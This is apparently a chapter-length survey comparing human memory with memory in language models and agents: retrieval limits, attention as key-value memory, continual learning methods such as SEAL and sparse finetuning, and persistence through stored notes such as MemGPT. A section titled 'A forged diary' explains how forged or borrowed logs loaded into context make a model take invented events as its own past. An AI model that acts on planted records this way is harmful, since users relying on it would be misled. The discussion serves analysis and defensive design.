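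Dates are easy to add to the text. In *Echo*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on conversations with a time stamp at every turn, so that it could answer questions such as whether the user had taken any days off school that year. But a date in the text helps only after the search has found the note. The software can also favor recent notes during the search by adding a bonus to their cosine scores. A bonus of 0.3 would raise the York note's score to 0.9 and put it ahead. However, the same rule could push an old note that is still correct, such as the user's birthplace, below newer notes that are less relevant.

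Splitting the record into passages also removes context. A passage that reads "She agreed to the second plan" is of little use without the passages that identify her and the plan. Similarity search has no counterpart to pattern separation in the hippocampus, where learning can push the activity patterns for overlapping routes apart until they are less alike than those for routes with less in common. The embedding model gives similar passages similar vectors, so the notes from ten weekly meetings about the same project end up close together.

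### Limits of embedding search

The number of dimensions limits which sets of notes a search can return. If four notes are points around a circle, in the order A, B, C, D, the two nearest to any query are always neighbors. A search that returns two notes can therefore produce only four of the six possible pairs, never A with C or B with D. A third dimension removes this restriction because the notes can be placed at the corners of a triangular pyramid, where every pair is adjacent.

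Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. Suppose there are n documents, and for every possible set of k there must be a query that returns exactly that set. Each document in the set must also beat every document outside it by a cosine margin of at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

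where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. The proof compares the queries for two different sets. Some document i is only in one set, and some document j only in the other. One query must score i above j by 2γ, and the other must score j above i by 2γ. The vectors of i and j are at most 2 apart, so the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and a ball of radius 1 + γ contains them all. It has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

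With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair, and at least 3,296 to return every possible set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. A store of 10,000 notes needs at least 33 dimensions to return every possible set of 10, so the bound is unlikely to limit an assistant's diary. However, real systems need more dimensions than this minimum.

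The team also built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Each question has two correct descriptions. The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions among their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 descriptions, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two.

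Much of the failure must come from how the embedding models turn text into vectors, rather than from having too few dimensions. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 descriptions, while the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Training one of the models on similar questions barely helped.

BM25, an older method that matches words, scored almost perfectly on the full test. Replacing the items in the descriptions with synonyms cut its score on the small version by more than 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly with all 46 descriptions in its context window. A model can therefore use a set of facts that an embedding search fails to find, but only if they fit in the window.

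### Attention as a key-value memory

Attention also searches by similarity, and Gershman and colleagues argue that the brain may do something comparable. In their account, the hippocampus stores keys, which serve to find a memory, and the neocortex stores values, which hold its content. They start from a simple model of learning in which connections between cells that are active together grow stronger. For each event, with its key k and value v as row vectors, the memory adds the product kᵀv to a matrix M that starts at zero. Multiplying a query q by M gives

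qM = Σₙ (q·kₙ) vₙ

which is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Dividing the matches by √d and applying softmax turns this into the attention formula of a transformer.

The equation also shows why pattern separation is useful. If two events have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query (1, 0) returns v₁ exactly. If the keys are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the same query returns v₁ + 0.8v₂, a mixture of the two events. Keys should therefore differ as much as possible, while values should preserve the content of the events, including what they have in common.

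Some findings about people fit this account. In one study, people remembered fewer word-location pairs as time passed, but the locations they remembered were as precise as before. This suggests that many memories become hard to retrieve even though they haven't faded. People can also sense that they know a name before they can produce it, and this feeling imperfectly predicts whether they will recognize the name later. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the feeling arises when a query matches a key but doesn't retrieve the value.

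They call the links between brains and transformers speculative. Irie and others have shown that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, is equivalent to a key-value memory of its training inputs and errors. The mathematics alone therefore can't establish that attention is episodic, because the key-value description also fits the weights that hold a model's general knowledge.

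A transformer also stores a separate key and value for every token, whereas in the equation above all events share one matrix, as memories in the brain share synapses. The cache of keys and values lasts only until the software deletes it, while the hippocampus helps people recall events from days or years earlier.

### Memory for the order of events

The strongest evidence for something like episodic memory in a transformer concerns the order of events. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They recruited 97 people who had finished the book within the past 30 days, showed them pairs of 50-word passages and asked which came first. They also gave two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the whole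 novel in context and then asked them the same question.

People and models were close to chance when the passages were near each other and improved as the distance grew. The models reached at least 70% accuracy on widely separated passages. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any distance, while the larger model did better than people when the passages were 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

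A reader could work out the order from the plot, since the murder comes before the solution. To test whether the models did this, the team shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences. The models' accuracy hardly changed, so they were not relying mainly on the story and probably had not simply memorized the published book.

The team then looked for a position signal in the vectors each attention head retrieves. They gave the models a list of 60,000 random nouns and found, for each head, the main direction along which these vectors varied with position. In each model, one head stood out. When the model reads a passage again in the question, this head attends to the passage's original place in the novel and retrieves a value vector that includes its position.

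Removing this signal from that head's output only while the model was rereading the two passages lowered accuracy by 10–15%, to near chance on average. In the smaller model, none of the other 1,023 heads was similarly necessary for high accuracy. Multiplying the signal by 1.75 raised that model's accuracy by up to 9%. Smaller experiments found a similar head in Mistral and Qwen models.

This is good evidence that the models retrieve and use a position signal, but much weaker evidence about how people do the task. The people had read the book over hours or days and no longer had it in front of them, while the models had access to every word. Similar accuracy curves can have different causes, and Pink and colleagues leave closer agreement between people and models on individual pairs to future work.

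The signal also marks position in the text, which does not always match date order. If retrieval software inserts the Leeds and York notes in order of similarity, their positions do not reliably show which is newer. The study did not test retrieved notes, but sorting them by date before inserting them would be a sensible precaution.

On other memory tests, people and models differ sharply. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included repeating digits, retelling a short story and answering questions about a map. The models were almost perfect on all ten. They repeated up to 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory made little consistent difference.

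This comparison also gave the models an advantage, because the text stayed in their context windows after people could no longer see it. Wang and colleagues then made the models store at most four notes and answer only from those. The models' scores moved much closer to people's, especially on working-memory tasks, although models and people didn't always forget the same kinds of things. Much of the gap in scores therefore comes from access to the original text.

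### The case for episodic memory in agents

Agents are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that agents working for months or years need episodic memory. Their example is an agent that helps maintain the Linux operating system, which has more than 40 million lines of code and decades of discussion behind it. The agent would need to know what changed, when and why it changed, and who was involved, without getting slower as the history grew.

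They list five properties that together distinguish episodic memory from other kinds: it lasts, its owner can reason about it explicitly, it can form after one exposure, it concerns a specific event, and it includes the event's context. The table gives their ratings of the main methods for language models. Fine-tuning means further training a model's weights on new examples.

| | Lasts | Explicit | One exposure | Specific event | Context |
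|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human episodic memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Context window | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text retrieval | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Pink and colleagues propose an external store that saves episodes from the context window and brings them back when needed. Their design also includes consolidation, which gradually turns episodes into changes in the weights.

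A context window already has four of the five properties, so a long enough one might seem to make the store unnecessary. The main objection is the amount of memory it would need. At ten tokens a line, the cache for the Linux code alone would take about 52 terabytes in Llama 3 8B. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash would need about 1.3 terabytes, so this objection weakens as designs reduce the size of the cache. But models also have trouble using everything in a long window, and more storage doesn't solve that.

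The low ratings for retrieval describe typical systems more than a fixed limit. The software can save a note after a single event, and the note can include the date, the people present and the reason for a decision. A carefully kept diary with a good search function could have all five properties.

### A forged diary

Suppose two instances of the same model work for different users. One spends a week fixing a company's payroll system and keeps a detailed log. The software then gives this log to the other instance and labels it as that instance's own. If someone asks the second instance why it postponed the Thursday update, it can answer as readily as the first, and in the same first-person voice.

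Two instances given the same log and question start from the same state, so nothing inside the network depends on which of them did the work. A header such as "written by another instance" might change the answer, but it is also text and could be false.

An invented log would also work if it was plausible. The Echo training data included questions about events that had never happened, which Liu and colleagues used to train the model not to be misled. Those false events are in the questions, so the model can detect that they are missing from the conversation. If a false event were in the log itself, the same check would confirm it.

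Rebuilding the key-value cache from a complete transcript restores a model's earlier state more fully than the hippocampus restores the brain activity of a past experience. But the model can do this equally well for a conversation that never took place, so the rebuilt cache doesn't show that the conversation happened. Saving the cache instead of the text wouldn't solve this, because anyone with the same weights can compute a cache from a forged transcript.

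People can be wrong about their past too, and may sincerely remember events that someone only suggested to them. But a person who reads a forged diary of their past week can usually check it against independent memories. Someone with severe amnesia may have no such memories, which would put them in much the same position as the model.

The log can supply the event, the time, the place and even the sentence "I was there", but it doesn't give the model a connection to the record that the model can use. If the log is genuine, a causal chain links the work to the record, but that chain runs through software outside the network, which has access to it only through the log's text. A digital signature could prove which instance wrote the log, and a model might recognize its own style, but either would be evidence about who wrote the text. Tulving's sense of having been there is part of the act of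 remembering, and neither the five properties nor any retrieval method described here includes a counterpart to it.

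## Long-term memory and learning after training

A person who spends a week fixing a payroll system has a log of the work, but also knows more about payroll and will probably fix the next fault faster. This knowledge and skill are part of long-term memory, which holds information for anywhere from minutes to a lifetime without keeping it active.

Psychologists divide long-term memory into declarative memory, which covers events (episodic) and facts (semantic), and nondeclarative memory, which includes habits and skills (procedural).

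A language model's weights function as both semantic and procedural memory. The same weights let a model name the capital of Australia and write grammatical French.

### A fast store and a slow store

Damage to the hippocampus and nearby tissue disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explain this with a fast-learning store in the hippocampus and a slow-learning one in the neocortex. Each time the hippocampus helps reinstate an event in the neocortex, the connections there change a little. A very old memory depends on the sum of these small changes, so it survives the loss of the hippocampus.

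The neocortex learns slowly because it has to find what many experiences have in common. A child who knows robins and sparrows may conclude that birds fly, and learning about penguins should then add an exception without erasing the rule. In the artificial networks that McClelland and colleagues studied, this worked only when the network learned each item gradually, interleaved with other items. Replay, the repeated reactivation of recent memories, mixes new events with older ones in this way, often during sleep.

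Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) revised the theory. In their version, the brain can replay events according to its goals, rather than in proportion to how often they happened. They also accept that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. Not all memory researchers accept the theory, but it has strongly influenced machine learning research.

### Catastrophic interference

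A network that stores everything in the same connections can lose old knowledge when it learns something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights is enough to show it:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the network should output 2 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the input (1, 0). With both weights at 1, it correctly outputs 2 for (1, 1) but incorrectly outputs 1 for (1, 0). Training on (1, 0) alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ has no effect on the output for that input. The network is now correct on (1, 0) but outputs 1 instead of 2 for (1, 1). Training that alternates between the two inputs finds w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, which give the correct output for both.

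For a network like this one, a single training step on input B changes the output for input A by

Δy(A) = η · error(B) · (A·B)

where η is the size of the step and error(B) is the target for B minus the network's answer. If A and B have nothing in common, their dot product is 0 and learning B does no harm to A. The formula is exact only for a single linear layer, but overlap causes trouble in larger networks too.

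Alternating between old and new examples, the machine version of replay, works, but the amount of old material to rehearse grows as the model learns more. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that developers now train models in several rounds, first on general text and later to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Replay would have to protect the results of every round.

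### The comparison with amnesia

A deployed model doesn't store anything from its context window in its weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

The best-known patient with this condition was Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards, Molaison could hold a conversation and still had his vocabulary, general knowledge and memories of his youth. But he forgot new events soon after his attention moved elsewhere, and failed to recognize people who had worked with him for years.

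The comparison fits in that a model also keeps what it learned before its training cutoff, can follow a conversation while the text is in its context window, and starts the next session with no trace of it.

A language model's memory deficit is broader than H.M.'s, because he could still retain new skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he made fewer errors, and he kept the improvement overnight, although he didn't remember having done the task before. His procedural memory still worked because it depends on parts of the brain that his surgery had left intact. A model that practices a task in a thousand separate sessions begins the last one with the same weights as the first.

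H.M. also lost some memories from the years before his operation. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, he lost them because they still depended partly on the hippocampus. A model has no memories in this intermediate state, since nothing in its weights depends on the context window.

### Self-written training data

The obvious way to get new text into a model's weights is to finetune the model on it, but this achieves very little with a single document. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using paragraphs from the reading test SQuAD. Without the paragraph in its context, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the paragraph and 33.5% after.

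Their method, SEAL, has the model write its own training material, which they call a self-edit. From a paragraph about a bridge that opened in 1932, for example, the model might derive the statement that people could cross the river there in 1940. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a paragraph and writes a list of its implications.
2. Software trains a copy of the model on the list.
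3. The copy answers questions about the paragraph without seeing it.
4. The software compares five lists for each paragraph, keeps the one that produced the best copy, and trains the original model to write more lists like it.

The copies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 32 numbers wide, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

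After two rounds with 50 paragraphs each, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 200 new paragraphs with 974 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a copy of the model learned one paragraph and when it learned all 200 together.

| Training material | One paragraph | 200 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The paragraph only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Paragraph and lists from the untrained model | 39.7 | 41.0 |
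| Paragraph and lists from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Learning to write better lists raised SEAL's score by 7.3 points in the single-paragraph test but only 2.8 in the 200-paragraph test. SEAL beat GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by about seven questions in the first test and by a clearer margin in the second.

SEAL also improved a small model's results on eight visual puzzles from the ARC test. Here the self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles and how long to train on them. The success rate rose from 20% (8 of 40 attempts) to 72.5% (29 of 40). Zweiger and colleagues had chosen puzzles that the model could solve after training with good settings, and it solved all of them with settings picked by people. The result therefore shows more about choosing training settings than about general reasoning.

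The method doesn't protect earlier learning. When the model learned paragraphs one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined but didn't collapse. Zweiger and colleagues tested only the earlier paragraphs, so the results don't show what happened to unrelated abilities such as arithmetic.

SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every paragraph it trains on, and testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. The 750 tests in one round took about six hours on two high-end processors. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure that a system uses to change itself and improve at a task. In SEAL, the model chooses only the training data and some settings, while people choose the update method and the test of success.

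### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues instead reduce the overlap between old and new knowledge. In one middle layer of a 22-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced the MLP with a table of a million slots, each with a trainable key and value. The layer finds the 32 keys that best match the current token and combines their values, much as attention does. Four heads search in parallel. The table is part of the weights, so it lasts from session to session, unlike the key-value cache.

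Reading few slots isn't enough to prevent interference, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. When the team trained every slot that a new fact activated, the model still lost earlier knowledge. They therefore score each slot i with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score(i) = (share of the batch's reads that go to slot i) × log((N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

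N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary training text (1,000 in the main experiments), and nᵢ is how many of them use slot i. Suppose two slots each receive 1% of the reads for a new fact. If all 1,000 batches use the first slot and only nine use the second, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. The software updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and no other weights.

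The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in many paraphrases. Lin and colleagues measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. Full finetuning, LoRA and the sparse method all brought F1 on the new facts above 0.7. On NaturalQuestions, a separate test of general knowledge, F1 fell by 89% after full finetuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse updates.

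These percentages are large relative falls from a low score, since the ordinary model scored only about 0.14 on NaturalQuestions before it learned the new facts. The baselines also used AdamW, a different training algorithm from the one that suited the sparse method. With the sparse method's algorithm, one LoRA run reached 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, a fall of about 36%. It forgot less but also learned less. Sparse updates still caused less forgetting when Lin and colleagues used AdamW for every method, so the advantage seems real even if its size depends on the setup.

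Learning trivia can also damage a model's skills. In one full finetuning run, F1 on the new facts reached 0.65, while the model's prediction error on school mathematics rose from 1.5 to 3.5. H.M.'s brain kept skills separate enough from memories of events that one could survive without the other, but an ordinary network stores new facts in the same weights that its old skills depend on.

Lin and colleagues also measured how widely the model spreads a fact by counting the slots that a question and all paraphrases of its answer had in common. They typically found between 100 and 500. To teach the model that the cat in the British comedy *Rising Damp* was named Vienna, they had to update only 25 of the 169 shared slots.

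Their model had the table from the start of its training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such tables to models after their general training. Sparse updates again caused very little forgetting, while full finetuning severely reduced performance on school mathematics.

### Learning in stages

Behrouz and colleagues come closest to copying the two-store theory. Their model has a chain of MLP blocks that update at different intervals, an arrangement from earlier work on nested learning. New information first affects the faster blocks, and their next update may overwrite it. Before that update, the model enters a phase the team calls sleep, in which it takes in little or no new text.

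The software computes the update for the faster block but doesn't apply it yet. It then adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block. The old version of the model is the teacher, and the version with the update and the new weights is the student. The teacher generates text, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token and to continue its texts similarly. Training changes only the new weights, so it can't overwrite what the slower block already stores. Finally, the software applies the update and clears the small additions the faster block received in earlier sleep phases.

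This replay differs from hippocampal replay because the model trains on text it generates itself, not on the original experience. Anything the teacher doesn't reproduce may be lost.

A second stage, called dreaming, builds on SEAL. The model writes practice texts about new material while activating randomly chosen groups of its weights, which is meant to bring in unrelated knowledge. The software selects the texts likely to change the model most, adds a few random ones, trains copies of the model on them, and rewards the model for the texts that helped.

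On the SQuAD test, the full method scored 48.9% for one paragraph and 46.2% for 200, while SEAL scored 46.7% and 43.2% in the same experiments. Without dreaming, the score for one paragraph fell to 35.7%, so self-written practice text accounts for most of the gain here as well. The full method solved 80% of the ARC puzzles. If that figure is based on 40 attempts, as SEAL's was, the method had three more successes than SEAL.

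The best evidence on forgetting comes from a translation experiment by Behrouz and colleagues. Models studied Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their training, one after the other, and then translated both into English. An ordinary model that relied on its context lost most of what it had gained. A model with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it studied each language alone. The researchers present these results in a graph and don't report how much the models lost of their older abilities, so we can't compare their method directly with sparse updates.

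Adding weights also postpones part of the problem. In practice, the software includes the extra weights from the start and keeps them switched off until the model needs them, so a model that kept learning for years would eventually use them all unless it discarded something.

### Weights or notes

The 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. Its argument relies mainly on networks that update some of their weights while they read, such as Titans, and on the suspicion that large developers are working on similar methods. The essay also presents the opposing case that a model with good notes, good search and a million-token context window may not need to learn as people do, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings. Some agents already learn to summarize finished subtasks, which reduces the text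 they need to keep in context to about a tenth.

The evidence so far favors notes for facts. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the model easily understands its paragraphs when they are in the context window. A system that stored the paragraph and retrieved it should therefore do much better than the 47% SEAL achieves from the weights. Lin and colleagues also call retrieval the natural solution for facts today.

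They argue for changing the weights so that an agent can learn skills. An agent that has fixed a thousand bugs may have learned something that no single note contains, and it is hard to know which old note would help with a new bug. This is plausible, but their experiments tested only facts. SEAL's puzzles come closer to testing a skill, but each attempt started from a fresh copy of the model, so nothing accumulated from one puzzle to the next.

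In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose combining an external store with occasional transfers to the weights, similar to the design that Pink and colleagues suggest for agents. They argue that a fixed model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its environment, and that long contexts are slow and reduce performance. Their design would update the weights rarely, which limits the opportunities for interference, but they have not shown that it works.

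The products the essay describes all use stored text. Claude and ChatGPT summarize past conversations and insert the summaries into new ones, and coding agents read a file of instructions at the start of each session. When the essay's author wrote in 2026, no leading model learned from use by changing its weights. In June 2026, Behrouz and colleagues still described language models as largely static after release. Neither account covers the second half of 2026.

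Cost is one obstacle to wider use. A server can process requests from many users together because the requests all use the same weights. If every user's conversations changed the weights, the server would have to store a separate set of changes for each person and would lose much of that efficiency. The essay therefore predicts that developers will begin with updates that many users can share, such as recent news, or with models that a company pays to keep trained on its own code and documents.

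## What persistence means, and how far stored notes provide it

When developers say that an assistant has persistent memory, they can mean several things. Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that she has stopped eating meat, and the assistant suggests a lentil stew. On Friday she opens a new session and asks what to cook. Persistence could then mean any of the following:

- Record persistence: Monday's conversation, or a set of notes about it, still exists on Friday.
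- State persistence: the keys and values that the network computed on Monday are available again on Friday.
- Behavioral persistence: Monday's conversation affects what the assistant does on Friday. It suggests a dish without meat, although the user doesn't mention her diet again.
- Autobiographical persistence: the assistant treats the record of Monday as its own past. If its store also contains another assistant's conversation with her, and she asks "What did you suggest last time?", it answers from the record marked as its own.

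These can occur separately. A transcript that no software loads is a record that affects nothing. A saved cache can remain after the text it was computed from is deleted. Training on a conversation can change a model's behavior even if someone then deletes the transcript, much as Henry Molaison's tracing improved although he didn't remember practicing. A forged diary can lead an assistant to treat invented events as its own past.

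### What each kind requires

Record persistence requires only writing things down and, if space runs short, choosing what to keep. For state persistence, software must keep the same weights and either the whole cache or all the text that produced it. Correcting one early word would change that word's keys and values and, from the second layer up, those of the tokens after it.

Behavioral persistence requires more of the software, which has to pick out from everything the user says that she has stopped eating meat, record it, and retrieve it when she asks about dinner without mentioning meat. If she later starts eating fish, the software has to revise the note and stop relying on the old version. Dorovatas and colleagues describe a dilemma for stores of separate notes, which grow without limit if they keep everything but may lose something critical if they are compressed aggressively.

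Revision can also conflict with record persistence. Overwriting "eats meat" with "vegetarian" helps with Friday's dinner, but leaves no answer to "When did I change my diet?" Software can avoid this with a weaker form of forgetting, in which it keeps the old note but no longer treats it as current. For example, RD-Forget, the system in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), marks older versions of a fact as inactive but can still retrieve them.

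Autobiographical persistence requires notes that record who said something, when, and which agent carried out an action. The system in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) keeps a timeline of when each fact was asserted and when a newer one superseded it. These dates help the software find the current value, but the notes must also identify whose actions they describe.

### Four hard cases

| | Record | State | Behavior | Own past |
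|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache deleted, then rebuilt from the full text | Survives | An equivalent copy | Same, apart from rounding | No change |
| Same notes, different model | Survives | Lost | Depends on the new model | Yes, if the notes say so |
| Same notes, two instances at once | Survives | A copy in each, if both load the full text | Changes in both | Yes, for both |
| Conversation replaced by its summary | Partly survives | Lost | Only what the summary covers | Yes, if the summary says so |

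Whether the state survives deletion of the cache depends on the definition of persistence. If persistence requires Monday's cache to exist without a break, deletion ends the state. If it only requires the same numbers to be available again, the state survives, since Lorup rebuilt caches that matched the originals bit for bit. Testing the model's output could not show which definition is right, because identical numbers lead to identical output.

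A different model can read the notes but can't use the old cache, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, gave three models the same stored text and word-matching search. The models scored between 47% and 51% on questions about updated facts. Changing the model mattered more in MIRIX, a system where the model also manages the memory. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini raised its score on questions about events in novels from 29.8% to 53.0%.

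The new model may also reject the notes. *CMI-Mem* (2026) warns that a model can detect a conflict between a retrieved note and what it learned in training, and follow its training. Two models given the same record can therefore behave differently.

If two instances share the same notes, each has an equally good claim to have had Monday's conversation, and their contexts differ as soon as they receive different messages. Suppose one promises the user to cancel a hotel booking and writes "I promised to cancel the booking" in the notes. The other will read this as its own promise, and both may try to cancel. Each note therefore needs a label for the instance that wrote it as well as for the agent. Autobiographical persistence also doesn't establish identity, because both instances have it and they can't both be the single instance that ran on Monday.

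If software deletes a conversation after summarizing it, nobody can rebuild the original cache. The network computes a new one from the summary, and whatever the summary omits can't affect later answers.

### The argument that models do not persist

A 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, has a section headed "LLMs are Memory-less Functions". The case for saying that a model does not persist between sessions has five premises:

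1. A conversation doesn't change the model's weights.
2. Software deletes the cache when the session ends.
3. A new session starts without any text from the old one.
4. The model's output depends only on its weights and its context.
5. What would have to persist is the network itself, without the software around it.

If all five are true, nothing from Monday's session can affect Friday's.

A model's weights do not change in ordinary use. This doesn't affect record persistence, because the record is stored outside the weights. It helps state persistence, because a saved cache can be reused only with the weights that produced it. Behavioral persistence can't come from changes to the weights, but it can still come from notes. For autobiographical persistence, unchanged weights mean that the network has no independent trace of the events a note describes, so it can't check the note against one.

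Deleting the cache doesn't affect a written record or behavior that depends on it. Deletion ends state persistence only if the text is also gone, or if persistence requires the state to exist without interruption. Keeping the cache wouldn't guarantee autobiographical persistence, because a saved cache may be forged, just as a diary may be.

The weakest premise is that a new session starts without old text. This is true of a model on its own, but not once software inserts a transcript or notes. Record persistence doesn't depend on this premise, because an unread archive is still a record. Loading the full transcript restores an equivalent state, while loading only notes does not, though notes can still change the assistant's behavior and let it treat Monday's session as its own past.

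A language model's output depends only on its weights and context, whichever sense of persistence is meant. This implies that nothing persists between sessions only if the new context is empty. Stored notes can change the model's behavior, but only once software loads them into the context. The same text restores the same state whoever wrote it, so autobiographical persistence remains vulnerable to forged notes.

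The last premise concerns what counts as part of the system. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as the model plus a harness, the code that builds prompts, calls tools and manages state. On that definition, the agent includes the record and any saved cache, and its behavior changes when its notes do. Its link to its own past is split between its parts, because the harness is causally connected to Monday's events but the network produces the sentence "I suggested lentil stew."

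The argument therefore holds for the network alone, but not for an agent whose software keeps notes. Much of the disagreement about whether "the model" remembers is about whether the term refers to the network or the agent.

### An agent that writes its own notes

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets a language model manage its own notes. The idea comes from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger by moving data between fast memory and disk.

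MemGPT divides the context window into three parts. The first contains fixed instructions that explain the memory system to the model. The second, called the working context, is a block of limited size that contains key facts about the user and the agent's persona. The third is a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. MemGPT also keeps two databases outside the window, one for every past message and one for any other text the model chooses to save.

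The software saves every message and reply automatically. The model saves or edits other notes by writing a function call, a structured instruction that the software carries out. It can do this at any point, for example when a user corrects an earlier statement. If an edit fails because the working context is full, the software returns the error so the model can try something else.

A nearly full window also triggers writing. Using the example thresholds that Packer and colleagues give, a window of 8,192 tokens would work as follows:

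1. At 70% of the window, or about 5,700 tokens, the software inserts a warning that it will soon remove messages. The model can then save what it considers important.
2. At 100%, the software removes messages amounting to half the window, about 80 messages of 50 tokens each.
3. It produces a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages.
4. The removed messages stay in the database, where the model can search them.

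The software builds every prompt from the same three parts, so a later session can start with the working context and the latest summary already loaded. The model has to search for anything else.

Summarizing summaries loses details over time. If a detail has an 80% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving five rounds is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Facts in the working context avoid this loss because the software doesn't summarize them, but the model has to recognize their importance before they leave the context.

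Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on conversations of five sessions, with about a dozen messages in each, by asking a question about something from an earlier session. GPT-4 Turbo answered 35.3% correctly from a summary of the sessions and 93.4% with MemGPT, which could search every message. At 50 tokens a message, however, the five sessions come to only about 3,000 tokens, which would have fitted easily in GPT-4 Turbo's window of 128,000. The experiment shows how much a summary can lose, but not that MemGPT does better than keeping a short conversation in the window.

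### Revising notes when something changes

MemGPT depends on the model to notice that an old note is wrong. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, describe their own prototype, CUPMEM, which checks for this after every session. Suppose a user who cycles to work mentions that she has broken her leg. CUPMEM then goes through these steps:

1. A language model extracts possible changes from the new session, here an injury that affects her physical condition.
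2. The software collects old notes on the same subject and on subjects that the change could affect, such as her commute. It also adds some from a general search.
3. A language model decides whether to keep each old note, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When she asks for a commuting plan, the answering model receives active notes as current facts and stale ones as history. If her way of commuting is marked as unknown, the system doesn't fall back on the bicycle.

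*MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system that makes such revisions offline, which its developers call dreaming. This process changes the notes, not the model's weights, unlike the dreaming stage that Behrouz and colleagues use. The software looks for conflicting notes about the same person or thing, archives the older one, and records which note replaced it. Later searches return only the active note.

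The developers' example also shows the danger of always preferring newer notes. One note correctly says that the manga artist Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for *Rurouni Kenshin*, and a newer one says he is famous for *The Fairly OddParents*. The test they took it from treats the most recent statement as correct, so the right move on that test is to archive the true note. A system that follows this rule can't distinguish corrections from mistakes, and a record of who made each statement would help with that.

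### Tests across sessions

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about long chat histories. The standard version has about 115,000 tokens of history per question. The questions test whether a system can find a fact, combine information from several sessions, reason about time, use updated information, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. Users in these histories often reveal facts indirectly, for example by asking about car insurance after buying a car.

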